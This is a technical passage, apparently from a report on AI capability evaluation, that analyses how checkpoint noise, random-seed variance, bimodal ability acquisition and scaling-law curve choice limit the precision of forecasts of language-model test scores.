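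A developer could copy the mid-run checkpoint, train the copy for a while with a falling learning rate, and test the copy. This takes extra compute but gives a fairer comparison with the older model. Averaging the parameters of recent checkpoints takes less compute. Wang and colleagues argue that the result approximates a model whose learning rate has already fallen, though they cite earlier work for this and did not measure it themselves. They use the averaged model only for testing and continue training from the original checkpoint. Testing a different model from the one in training is acceptable if the purpose is to learn what the compute used so far can produce.

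Neither method shows what fine-tuning will add. Wang and colleagues trained twelve small models with different methods, ranked them, and then fine-tuned them all the same way. When they scored one answer per problem, half of all pairs changed order after fine-tuning, so the earlier ranking predicted the later one no better than chance. With the 16-attempt score, 23% changed order. These figures may not apply to models that differ fourfold in compute, because the models tested had only 243 million active parameters and pairs of similar ability change order easily.

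Smoothing scores across checkpoints helps predict which of two unfinished runs will finish with the better score. Heineman and colleagues used a moving average of each run's scores that gave more weight to recent checkpoints. At almost every stage of training, this predicted the better run more accurately than the latest checkpoint alone.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers usually follow the main training run with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that earn a high reward. Scores can change greatly at this stage for reasons that have little to do with ability. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports HumanEval scores of 7.3%, 20.1%, 27.4% and 73.2% after one pass through the data for models trained with four different combinations of tasks and rewards. The paper attributes these differences mostly to how quickly each model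 learned the expected answer format. After five passes, programming and mathematics scores were similar across most runs, although one run dipped at that point and later recovered. A danger test early in this training could therefore have recorded 7% for a model that needed only a little more training to score much higher.

Answer noise can also look like a change in score between checkpoints. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) reports that repeated evaluations of fixed checkpoints during reinforcement learning had standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.3 points for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but 4.2 to 5.6 points for one with 4 billion. The smallest model's score under the standard method rose from 59.0% at step 140 to 66.5% at step 230. That 7.5-point rise is barely larger than the standard deviation of the difference between single evaluations at the two steps, which is 7 points.

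Small tests make this fluctuation worse. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of many such training runs, Verma (2026) describes results on 36 questions that changed order when he expanded the test to 500. At a score near 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 questions and 2 with 500.

None of these works isolates checkpoint noise during reinforcement learning. Doing so would require many closely spaced checkpoints and enough repeated answers from each one to subtract the answer noise. The most reliable measurements of c therefore come from the main training run, but the models that developers test for dangerous capabilities have usually also been through reinforcement learning.

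## Differences between training runs that differ only in chance

Averaging the scores of several checkpoints gives a good estimate of one training run's performance. A second run with the same recipe and compute would perform slightly differently, and on some tasks very differently. The only direct way to measure these differences is to train the same model several times.

### Ten models from one recipe

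For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, an unusually large size for this kind of experiment. Each run took about 9 × 10²¹ operations. All ten runs used the same text in the same order and differed only in their starting parameters. The researchers saved 21 checkpoints of each model and scored them on 13 tests. For each test, they calculated the standard deviation of the ten scores at every checkpoint, then averaged the 21 results.

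They compared this seed variance with the 95% interval that comes from having a finite number of questions, and said it was generally well below the interval. But the two figures are on different scales because the half-width of a 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors, so the table divides the half-width by 1.96 to make them comparable. All figures are in percentage points except the number of questions and the ratio in the last column.

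| Test | Questions | Seed standard deviation | 95% half-width | Standard error from finite questions | Seed figure divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.4 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 1,165 | 0.80 | 2.74 | 1.40 | 0.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 1.11 | 3.98 | 2.03 | 0.5 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 2.15 | 8.30 | 4.23 | 0.5 |
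| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11,313 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 1.1 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 6,511 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 1.6 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5,000 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 1.6 |

The seed figure is smaller than the question error on every test when each is in its original units. When both are in the same unit, the seed figure is about as large as the question error on GSM8K and TriviaQA, and more than 1.5 times as large on BBH and MATH. A developer who reports only the usual error bar on BBH and MATH therefore leaves out the larger source of uncertainty about the recipe.

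These estimates are rough, because a standard deviation calculated from ten runs has a standard error of about 24% of its own value. Averaging over checkpoints can also hide a trend. On HumanEval, the standard deviation across the ten runs was 1.75 points at the final checkpoint but averaged 1.11 over training. Runs that all score close to zero have little room to differ, and the models reached only 12% by the end, so the final figure is probably the better guide. HumanEval fits rather poorly with Madaan and colleagues' judgment, based on their plots, that the spread stays fairly constant as scores rise.

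If seed variance is the only source of noise, the smallest detectable difference between two runs is 2.8 × √2, or about four, times the seed standard deviation. That is 3.2 points on ARC Challenge, and 4.4 or 6.9 points on HumanEval depending on which of the two estimates is right. The curves that Krajewski and colleagues fitted have slopes of roughly 3 points per doubling of compute at these scores. The smallest difference in compute that can be detected despite chance differences between runs is therefore about 2x on ARC Challenge and between 2.7x and 4.7x on HumanEval. These conversions are approximate because the slopes come from other models.

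### More seeds, smaller models

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied more runs of much smaller models. They added 45 training runs to the public Pythia family, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changed both the starting parameters and the order and grouping of the training text. The largest of these runs used less than a tenth as much compute as one of Madaan and colleagues' runs.

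Average accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but the models often disagreed on individual questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two models always choose the same option and 0 if they agree no more often than expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally popular options, this means two models choose the same option on only about 62% of questions, even if their scores are the same.

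Two of the fifty runs, both with 410 million parameters, had loss spikes during training and final scores more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Statistics of their parameters, such as how widely the weights varied, departed from the normal pattern long before the scores did. These statistics are of limited use as an early warning, because van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably from them.

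Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, measured how much the probability of the correct option for each question varied across eight seeds of the 410-million-parameter model. The standard deviation was about 6 percentage points for a question at the 10th percentile of variability and more than 21 for one at the 90th. HellaSwag had about three times the noise of MMLU, even after a correction for difficulty. The researchers suggest that this is because HellaSwag's wrong options were chosen to seem plausible to weak models, so a small change in probabilities is enough to change the answer.

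HellaSwag thus has some of the least stable questions but the most stable total score in the table above. The models in the two studies differ greatly in size, which may explain part of the contrast. But the same pattern would be expected if the result on each question varied independently, because ten thousand independent fluctuations mostly cancel out in the total.

### Fine-tuning can vary more than training from scratch

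Developers fine-tune a model before they release it, and this stage has its own random seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned an existing model to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks interpreting small differences between training recipes before they repeated one recipe with three seeds. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured.

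The reported sampling error for a test of this size is ±3.4 points, and the reported training variance is roughly twice that. If the 3.4 points are a 95% half-width, as such figures usually are, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across seeds, 4.4 points, is about 2.5 times as large. Three runs are far too few to estimate this ratio precisely. If scores are normally distributed across seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 2 to 28 points.

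The scores may not follow a normal distribution, because two runs scored close together and the third scored far lower. The low run scored about 20 points worse than the others on logic and left out the requested final answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. In one comparison of two seeds, the share of true statements that the model correctly labelled as true fell from 85% to 17%, while its results on the other two kinds of statement barely changed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the drop to a shift in how readily the model answered "unknown" rather than to a loss of reasoning ability. A test for dangerous capabilities that marks only the final answer would record such a shift as a large change in capability.

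### Ability and luck with the questions

Runs can score differently on a test for two reasons. Some may be better than others at that kind of task, and even equally able runs may differ in how well they happen to suit the particular questions. A longer test would remove most of the second kind of variation but not the first.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argued that for ordinary image classifiers, almost all of the spread between runs comes from the particular pictures in the test set, not from some runs being better overall. He trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. After full training, scores on the 10,000 test pictures had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. He then split the test pictures in half. If some runs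 were better overall, those that did well on the first half should also have done well on the second. The quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points.

Across training runs, a fully trained network's errors on different pictures are almost independent. About 36.2% of the runs classified one difficult picture correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 22.0% of runs would get both right, and 21.8% did. A run with a high score has got a few more of the difficult pictures right by chance.

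This leads to a formula that separates the two sources. Let V be the variance of the test score across runs, n the number of questions, and eᵢ the share of runs that fail question i. The variance of real ability across runs is

s² = n/(n − 1) × [V − (1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)]

The sum is the variance the test score would have if every question were an independent coin toss with its own odds. Any observed variance beyond that must come from questions that runs tend to get right or wrong together, as happens when runs differ in ability. For CIFAR-10, independent coin tosses would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, nearly all of the observed 0.149, and the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.033 points for real differences in ability. Jordan found a similar 0.034 on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset.

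Suppose ten training runs of a language model have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a test of 1,000 questions, and eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) averages 0.125. The coin tosses contribute a standard deviation of √(0.125/1,000), or 1.1 points. Subtracting their variance leaves 1.5² − 1.1², so the real differences between runs have a standard deviation of about 1.0 point. If the models sample their answers, the subtraction also removes the noise from sampling, because luck on one question does not affect the next.

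The value of s in the variance of a comparison between two models is therefore 1.0, not 1.5. The term for question noise already includes the rest, because when two runs disagree on individual questions, the gap between them varies from question to question. On a test with 40 tasks, these chance disagreements would contribute 5.6 points and hide a real difference of 1 point.

A developer who has several runs but no record of individual answers can use Jordan's first method, which estimates s² directly from the covariance between scores on two halves of the test. Both methods need several runs, and the result will be very uncertain with only three or four.

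### Whether the argument carries over to language models

Language models resemble several of the exceptions Jordan found to his own result. After only four passes through the data, his networks had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, of which 0.52 was real. Language models often see most of their training text only once, though a pass through a huge text collection is hard to compare with a pass through a small set of pictures.

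Runs also differed more in real ability when the test differed from the training material. When Jordan tested ImageNet models on sketches instead of photographs, the standard deviation of real ability across runs was 0.257 points, more than seven times its value on photographs. Exam questions and simulated cyberattacks are unlike most of the web text that language models learn from, so runs may also differ more in real ability on those tests.

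The other exception was BERT, a language model. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of it 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. For the smaller model, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.80 points, of which 0.21 reflected real differences between runs. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so the spread came almost entirely from some runs being worse than others.

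Madaan and colleagues provide some direct evidence about models trained from scratch, because they also scored their ten runs on 100-question subsets that earlier researchers had selected to represent the full tests. If all the variation were luck with individual questions, reducing HellaSwag from 10,042 questions to 100 should raise the seed standard deviation by a factor of √100.42, or about 10. It rose from 0.21 to 2.06 points, a factor of 9.8, so HellaSwag behaves like Jordan's image tests. For ARC Challenge, the same reasoning predicts a factor of 3.4, but the standard deviation rose only from 0.80 to 1.80 points, a factor of 2.3. Solving for the part that does not depend on the number of questions gives real differences between runs of about 0.6 points. This estimate is rough because the 100 questions were not a random sample.

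The last column of the table above shows that the seed standard deviation on BBH and MATH is 1.6 times the standard error from finite questions. If runs succeeded or failed independently on each question, the seed standard deviation could not exceed that standard error, and the two would be equal only if every question were equally hard. The runs must therefore have differed in something that affects many questions at once.

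Score differences between runs that differ only in random seed need not reflect differences in knowledge. On MMLU, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.57 points when these models had to choose a lettered option, a format in which they scored close to the guessing level. It fell to 0.22 points when the researchers scored the same 14,042 questions by comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts. Most of the spread in the lettered version probably came from how each model handled the letters.

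Small Pythia models trained with different seeds also appear to differ in real ability. Van der Wal and colleagues standardised scores on four tests to a variance of 1 across seeds, then averaged each run's four scores. If a run's scores on the four tests were unrelated, the average would have a variance of about 0.25. At the four model sizes without outliers, the variance was between 0.58 and 0.84. Runs that did well on one test therefore tended to do well on the others, even though the tests had no questions in common.

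Jordan's conclusion therefore holds for some tests of language models but not others. A large spread between seeds on a short test is weak evidence that the runs differ in ability, because luck with the questions alone could produce it. When the spread is larger than this luck would explain, as on BBH, the excess limits predictions, and adding more questions of the same kind would not remove it.

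### Abilities that only some runs acquire

The calculations so far use a standard deviation to summarize the differences between runs. This is sensible if most runs are near the average, but on some tasks hardly any are.

Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes, the scores formed a low cluster and a high one. As the models grew, the most common score jumped suddenly, but the share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually. Below a certain size, no run succeeded. As soon as models had enough layers, some runs did very well, though most did so only at much larger sizes.

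Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took a finished model from the Qwen2.5 family, replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each setting. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two clusters. One scored near 0% because its answers were not in a valid format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. All 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 25% or higher. Training the smaller model on more MMLU data had the same effect as using the larger model.

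These 80 copies shared nearly all their parameters at the start, so they are not equivalent to 80 independent training runs. Which cluster a copy fell into also depended more on whether it learned to answer in the right format than on its knowledge. But the split remained when the researchers measured the loss on the MMLU answers, so it was not an artefact of pass-or-fail marking.

The loss on the training text, by contrast, formed a single smooth cluster. This matters for compute-based assessments because developers can measure effective compute by loss. Two runs could have the same training compute and nearly the same loss, and therefore the same effective compute, while only one has acquired the ability that the test measures.

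*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* proposes an explanation for what differs inside such runs. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. It has many attention heads, and each learns its own pattern of which earlier tokens to use. To continue a repeated sequence, for example, a model must find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. One head can learn to look at the preceding token and another to copy, and the model needs both.

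The researchers followed this repetition task through the saved checkpoints of the ten-seed Pythia models. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for most of the early training, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, at a different time for each seed. The jump came earlier on average in larger models. All ten seeds succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did.

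To test whether attention patterns caused the jump, the researchers took the last checkpoint before the jump and forced 16 heads to use the patterns from the checkpoint after it. This recovered most of the improvement with no further training. The evidence is good for the simple tasks they studied, each consisting mainly of a single prompt. Nobody has shown that abilities such as planning a cyberattack depend on a few attention patterns in the same way. Ten successes out of ten are also consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%.

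If abilities do jump at random times during training, a test at a fixed amount of compute will measure some runs before the jump and others after it.

### Why an average misleads when runs form two clusters

Suppose a training run scores 65% on a test if it has acquired some ability and 5% if it has not. At one amount of compute, 30% of runs acquire the ability, and at four times that amount, 60% do. The average score rises from 23% to 41%, a gain of 18 points, or 9 points per doubling of compute. The standard deviation across runs is about 27 points at the lower amount and 29 at the higher.

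These numbers are all correct, but a developer with one run of each size could not observe any of them. This table lists the possible results.

| Smaller run | Larger run | Probability | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | 28% | 0 points |
| Fails | Succeeds | 42% | +60 points |
| Succeeds | Fails | 12% | −60 points |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 18% | 0 points |

The developer will measure no gain in 46% of cases and will never measure a gain near 18 points. The usual range of 1.96 standard deviations around the average for the smaller size would run from −31% to 77%, which includes impossible negative scores and does not show the gap in the middle.

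The average is especially misleading when compared with a warning line. If the line is at 50%, an average of 23% looks safe even though three runs in ten are above the line. Repeating the smaller run three times would not reliably reveal the problem, because all three runs would score below the line about a third of the time.

When scores fall into two clusters, the useful quantities are the probability that a training run succeeds and the score of a successful run. The score is easy to measure once a run has succeeded. Estimating the probability takes many runs, because each run provides only one success or failure. Distinguishing a 30% chance of success from a 60% chance takes 40 to 50 runs of each size, the same as the number of attempts needed from each of two model versions to distinguish those success rates on a simulated attack.

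This is consistent with the modest standard deviations that Madaan and colleagues measured, because a broad test covers many abilities. If the test in the example drew equally on 100 separate abilities, each acquired by 30% of runs independently of the others, the average would still be 23%, but the standard deviation would fall from 27 points to 2.7, and the scores would follow a bell curve. The runs would have similar total scores even though they had acquired different abilities.

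This averaging helps less on tests of hazardous tasks, because they have few tasks and a long attack can fail completely if the model lacks one required ability. Scores on a test like AISI's simulated networks may therefore vary more between seeds than scores on a broad public test.

### Large models are trained once

Developers of the most capable models do not publish repeated full-scale runs, and probably carry out few because of the cost. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is more than 1,000 times the compute that Madaan and colleagues used for one run. Haupt and colleagues looked for seed data to support their method and wrote that no public replication with several seeds exists at frontier scale.

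A single training run cannot show how much another would have differed. The seed variance of a frontier model must therefore be inferred from other evidence, usually from models hundreds or thousands of times smaller. Even the link that Heineman and colleagues found between checkpoint noise and seed variance comes from models with only one billion parameters.

A developer can learn more by repeating the stages of training that take less compute. Fine-tuning the same large model several times with different seeds measures the variation that fine-tuning adds, though every copy inherits whatever the original run did or did not learn. Even this can require many runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to detect a difference of 6.3 points with 90% power, and about 40 seeds for a difference of 3.2 points,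 but they could not run that many in either case. Zhao and colleagues replaced a few layers with random values and retrained the model, which takes less compute than a full run but leaves most of the original parameters in place.

### Whether larger models vary less

If seed variance shrank steadily as models grew, small models would provide a safe upper limit. The evidence for this is mixed.

The most systematic measurements across sizes come from image generators. Dufour, Efros and Pérez trained several hundred at four sizes for *The FID Lottery* (2026). They scored the models by FID, which measures how far the statistics of a large set of generated images are from those of real ones (lower is better). For one size, they trained 25 models and scored ten sets of images from each. The average FID was 34.7, and the standard deviation between models was 0.44, about three times the standard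 deviation between sets of images from the same model.

As Dufour and colleagues increased model size and compute, the spread between runs stayed at roughly 1 to 2% of the average FID, so in absolute terms it shrank only as fast as the score improved. Runs with the luckiest seeds reached a given FID with as little as half the compute of the unluckiest. FID is a graded measure of image statistics, and pass-or-fail tests of language models may not behave the same way.

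Some results suggest that larger language models vary less between runs. Every Pythia run at the two largest sizes learned the repetition task, and the larger Qwen2.5 model did not split into clusters on the data that split the smaller one. Other results suggest the opposite. The only two outliers among the fifty Pythia runs were both at the largest size, but this is weak evidence because two outliers placed at random would fall at the same size about 18% of the time. The larger version of BERT was also far less stable in fine-tuning than the smaller one.

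An experiment by Zhao and colleagues on English grammar shows that increasing model size can split the scores of training runs into two groups. They trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one, and then tested them on sentences where the rules give different answers. Models with three layers applied neither rule consistently, so their scores formed a single cluster around 70%. Models with six layers followed a rule more consistently, but which rule they learned depended on chance, so most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%.

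Much of this conflicting evidence can be reconciled if the spread depends on how much of a particular ability a model has learned. When runs form two clusters, the standard deviation is proportional to √(q(1 − q)), where q is the probability that a run acquires the ability. It is zero when no runs succeed, largest when half do, and zero again when all do. Increasing scale therefore reduces the spread on tasks that models have nearly mastered and raises it on tasks they are just beginning to learn.

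Haupt and colleagues were also unsure whether scaling would reduce noise, as easy questions become saturated, or increase it, as testers move to harder ones. Tests of dangerous capabilities are useful as warnings only while they are hard. On such a test, a small spread in scores among small models may mean only that none of them was large enough to succeed.

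## Forecasts fitted to smaller models

To estimate how a planned model will perform, forecasters train a series of smaller models, fit a curve to their results and extend it to the larger size. Using several models can give a more precise estimate of the average effect of compute than comparing only two. But the forecast also depends on the shape of the curve, which the forecaster has to assume.

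### From compute to loss to score

The usual method has two steps. The forecaster first fits the usual scaling law, which predicts loss from the number of parameters N and training tokens D, to the small models' loss on the text of the correct answers. The second step fits an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a score:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the range above it, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the rise, and k sets how steep the rise is. The scaling law gives the planned model's expected loss from its N and D, and the S-shaped curve converts that loss into an expected score. Predicting the loss first is useful because the loss can improve while small models still score no better than guessing.

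The second step can also magnify errors from the first. In the middle of the rise, the score changes by ak/4 points per unit of loss. For example, if a is 75 points and k is 10, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss becomes an error of almost 4 points in the predicted score.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this method to predict the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from a "ladder" of much smaller ones. The predictions were within 2 points on four tasks and missed by about 4 points on average. That was a good result for such a large jump in size, but the average error was roughly as large as the gain from doubling compute on a test like ARC Challenge.

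Later forecasts of this kind have sometimes come much closer. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a version that also converts the average of 17 predicted task scores into a broader score called CORE. This version predicted 0.384 for a model that scored 0.387. The published error bar on the observed score, 0.0015, covers only variation between repeated evaluations, not uncertainty in the extrapolation. One close result also can't show how large the typical miss would be. Averaging also reduces the error, because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If 17 forecasts had independent errors of about 4 points each, their average would be off by only about 1 point.

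Krajewski and colleagues argue that errors in the two steps compound, and they got better predictions by going straight from compute to score. Bhagia and colleagues had introduced the middle step because the standard power law for loss could not describe task scores. Krajewski and colleagues avoided this problem by applying their power law to the logarithm of the score, which produces an S-shaped curve.

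On all five tests, the average forecast error was smaller than the effect of one doubling of compute. Dividing each error by the slope of the test's curve at 10²² operations gives 0.2 doublings on ARC Challenge, 0.4 on HumanEval, 0.5 on TriviaQA, 0.6 on GSM8K and 0.8 on LBPP. This is the best evidence that score forecasts can be useful, though it comes from one training recipe and a fairly short extrapolation.

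### The average trend and the next model

Even if a forecaster knows the right kind of curve, chance limits how much they can learn from a handful of models. Suppose there are five models, each trained with four times the compute of the one before, and the expected score rises by the same number of points at each step. The expected scores then form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Each model's actual score differs from this line by a random amount with standard deviation s, which includes all the noise that varies from model to model.

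The precision of the fitted slope depends on how widely the models are spread. Counting in fourfold steps, they lie 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 steps from the middle one, and the squares of these distances add up to 10. The standard error of the average gain per step is therefore

s/√10 ≈ 0.32s

Subtracting the scores of two adjacent models would give a standard error of √2 × s, or 1.41s. Fitting all five models is more than four times as precise.

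The next model lies three steps from the middle. The variance of the error in predicting its score is

s² × (1 + 1/5 + 3²/10) = 2.1s²

so the standard error is 1.45s. The 1/5 comes from uncertainty about the height of the line, and the 3²/10 from uncertainty about its slope, which grows with distance. The 1 is the random variation of the next run itself, and nothing the developer does with the small models can reduce it. This table shows what happens when the developer repeats each of the five sizes with different seeds.

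| Runs at each size | Standard error of the average gain per step | Standard error for the next single model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32s | 1.45s |
| 4 | 0.16s | 1.13s |
| 10 | 0.10s | 1.05s |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.00s |

Repeating the runs also takes a lot of compute. Together, one run at each of the five sizes takes a third as much compute as the next model, so four runs at each size would take more than the model they are meant to predict.

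The forecaster usually doesn't know s and has to estimate it from how far the models fall from the fitted line. Five points provide little information about s, because fitting the line uses two of the five degrees of freedom. The multiplier for a 95% interval therefore rises from 1.96 to 3.18, and the half-width of the interval for the next model is 3.18 × 1.45s, or about 4.6s, where s is now the estimate.

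If the five scores rise by 10 points per step on average and the estimated s is 1.5 points, the 95% interval for the average gain runs from 8.5 to 11.5 points. If the line predicts 60% for the next model, the 95% interval for that model's score is wider, from about 53% to 67%. A developer can therefore know the average trend quite precisely and still not know whether the next model will score well above or below it.

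Errors in some small models matter more than errors in others. Lourie and colleagues, in the appendix to *Small-Scale Experiments*, give a formula for how much each model contributes to an extrapolation. They apply it to the logarithm of the loss, but the algebra is the same for scores on a straight line. With K equally spaced models, the weight of model j in a prediction at position u is

1/K + (u − ū)(j − ū)/S

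where ū is the middle position and S is the sum of squared distances, 10 in this example. For the next model, the weights from smallest to largest are −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If the largest small model happens to score 1 point too high, the forecast rises by 0.8 points. The same error in the middle model raises it by only 0.2, and in the smallest model it lowers the forecast by 0.4. For a model three steps beyond the largest, the weight of that largest model is 1.2, so the forecast error is bigger than the original one.

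These calculations assume favourable conditions, in which s is the same at every size, the expected scores lie on a straight line, and the errors follow a bell curve. The last assumption fails when runs split into two clusters.

### Whether the shape of the curve is known

*Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* describes 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and reports accurate forecasts of average error across many tasks, made from runs with 20 times less compute. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed the project's results for 46 individual tasks and found that only 18 (39%) closely followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss.

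The other 28 tasks failed in different ways. On some, scores fell as the loss improved, or rose and then fell. Others showed a trend with a lot of scatter, or no trend. On the tasks labeled "breakthrough", scores stayed flat and then rose steeply.

Trends also changed with the text used to measure loss, a detail that a forecaster might consider unimportant. Researchers who compare models trained on different data need to measure loss on the same held-out text. On HellaSwag, models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the same change reversed which collection looked better.

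Lourie, Hu and Cho then compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, one group's scores rose and fell as the loss improved, while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups differed in model design and question format, and one offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. When the models' losses are close together, the sum of squared distances in the slope formula is small, so even modest noise can hide a real trend.

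Some of the 61% of tasks outside the 39% figure may therefore still be predictable in principle. Noise or a narrow range may have hidden a clear trend, and a breakthrough task may follow an S-shaped curve that a test for straight lines rejects. Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to current practice and allow that better methods may overcome the problem. They recommend that forecasters check for a trend on each task and in their own setup before relying on it.

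Krajewski and colleagues' work partly answers this pessimism, but it also shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of curve. They fitted a simple curve and a more flexible one, with a bend, to the same small models. Over twelve tests, the average errors were similar, at 2.0 points for the simple curve and 2.5 for the flexible one, and each curve was more accurate on six tests. On Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the simple curve missed by 1.2 points and the flexible one by 3.6. On LAMBADA, where models predict the last word of a passage, the simple curve missed by 2.6 points and the flexible one by 0.4. Nobody could have known which curve would be more accurate on each test before seeing the larger models' scores.

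### Predicting loss instead

One response is to forecast only the loss, which behaves more regularly. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of models with 268 million. The typical error was about 0.0045 bits per character (loss averaged over characters instead of tokens).

That precision took hundreds of trials at each size to find good training settings, such as the learning rate. Small models are especially sensitive to these choices. In a random search, 7.9% of settings brought a model with 4 million parameters within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million. A researcher who tries 16 random settings at each size would therefore have about a 27% chance of missing this range with the smaller model, but only a 0.5% chance with the larger one.

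This kind of error does not average out because, apart from seed noise, a limited search can only find a loss that is too high. The error is usually largest for the smallest models, which makes the fitted curve fall too steeply and the forecast for a large model too optimistic.

Long extrapolations of loss are also fragile. When Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because the estimates of E, the loss that no amount of scaling removes, varied greatly. The same uncertainty affected their comparison of two ways to arrange the layers of a Transformer. The fitted curves predicted that one design would overtake the other at sizes beyond those tested if each had its own E, but not if both shared one.

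A good loss forecast helps predict capability only if models with the same loss have the same abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites earlier evidence that this is roughly true when the training data stay fixed, even if the models differ in size, design or training settings. In the comparison of layer arrangements, both designs also showed the same relationship between loss and scores on tasks such as ARC Easy. Where this holds, a developer who only wants to improve a model can concentrate on reducing the loss, without predicting which abilities will follow.

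A safety forecast needs more than a predicted loss. Lourie and colleagues note that the relationship between loss and a particular ability can be irregular, and that the ability may not even rise steadily as loss falls. If no existing model has reached the planned loss, nobody has observed the relationship at that level. The relationship also stops holding when the data change, as they may well do between model generations. Even with fixed data, Zhao and colleagues found that only some of the runs with nearly the same loss had acquired an ability.

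### Forecasting without a fixed curve

A forecaster can also predict scores without choosing a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes NeuNeu, a small neural network trained on the score histories of many public training runs. NeuNeu takes the scores from the first 20% of a new run, along with the probabilities the model being trained assigns to individual tokens, and predicts the scores over the remaining 80%.

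Across 66 tasks, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve. The researchers gave the S-shaped curve an advantage by supplying the true loss at each later point, so none of its error came from the first step of the two-step method. On MMLU, NeuNeu's error was 2.0 points and the S-shaped curve's was 3.6, hardly better than the 3.9 from always predicting the task's average score.

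NeuNeu predicted the same scores to within 1.99 points on average, so unpredictable variation in those scores can account for at most that much of the average error. At least 1.6 points of the S-shaped curve's error were therefore avoidable. A version of the network given only the early scores, and no loss data, achieved about 90% of the improvement. Part of this gain may have come from using the early results of the particular run, which the S-shaped curve could not do, and part from having no fixed formula.

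NeuNeu also estimates the uncertainty of its forecasts. Its intervals were meant to contain the true score 80% of the time and did so 77.6% of the time. This is an average over many tasks and runs, so the intervals for one task could still be much too narrow. The tests included only multiple-choice and similar classification tasks. The forecasts covered the rest of a run, given its first fifth, which is a different problem from predicting a larger run that has not started.

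### Telling a wrong curve from noise

A forecast can miss badly even without noise. In this illustrative calculation, the true scores follow Krajewski and colleagues' formula, and each fourfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by 0.6, about the rate their GSM8K curve implies. The forecaster measures five models perfectly and extends a straight line to the next model.

| Scores of the five models | Straight-line forecast | True score of the next model |
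|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0%, 0.7%, 5%, 17% | 16% | 34% |
| 0.7%, 5%, 17%, 34%, 52% | 61% | 68% |
| 17%, 34%, 52%, 68%, 79% | 98% | 87% |

A straight line looks like a poor fit to the first row but a reasonable fit to the third. If the forecaster knew from repeated runs that s was 1 point, the 95% interval would be about ±2.8 points, and the true score would be outside it in all three rows. For a test of dangerous capabilities, the first row is the most worrying because the forecast is less than half the true score.

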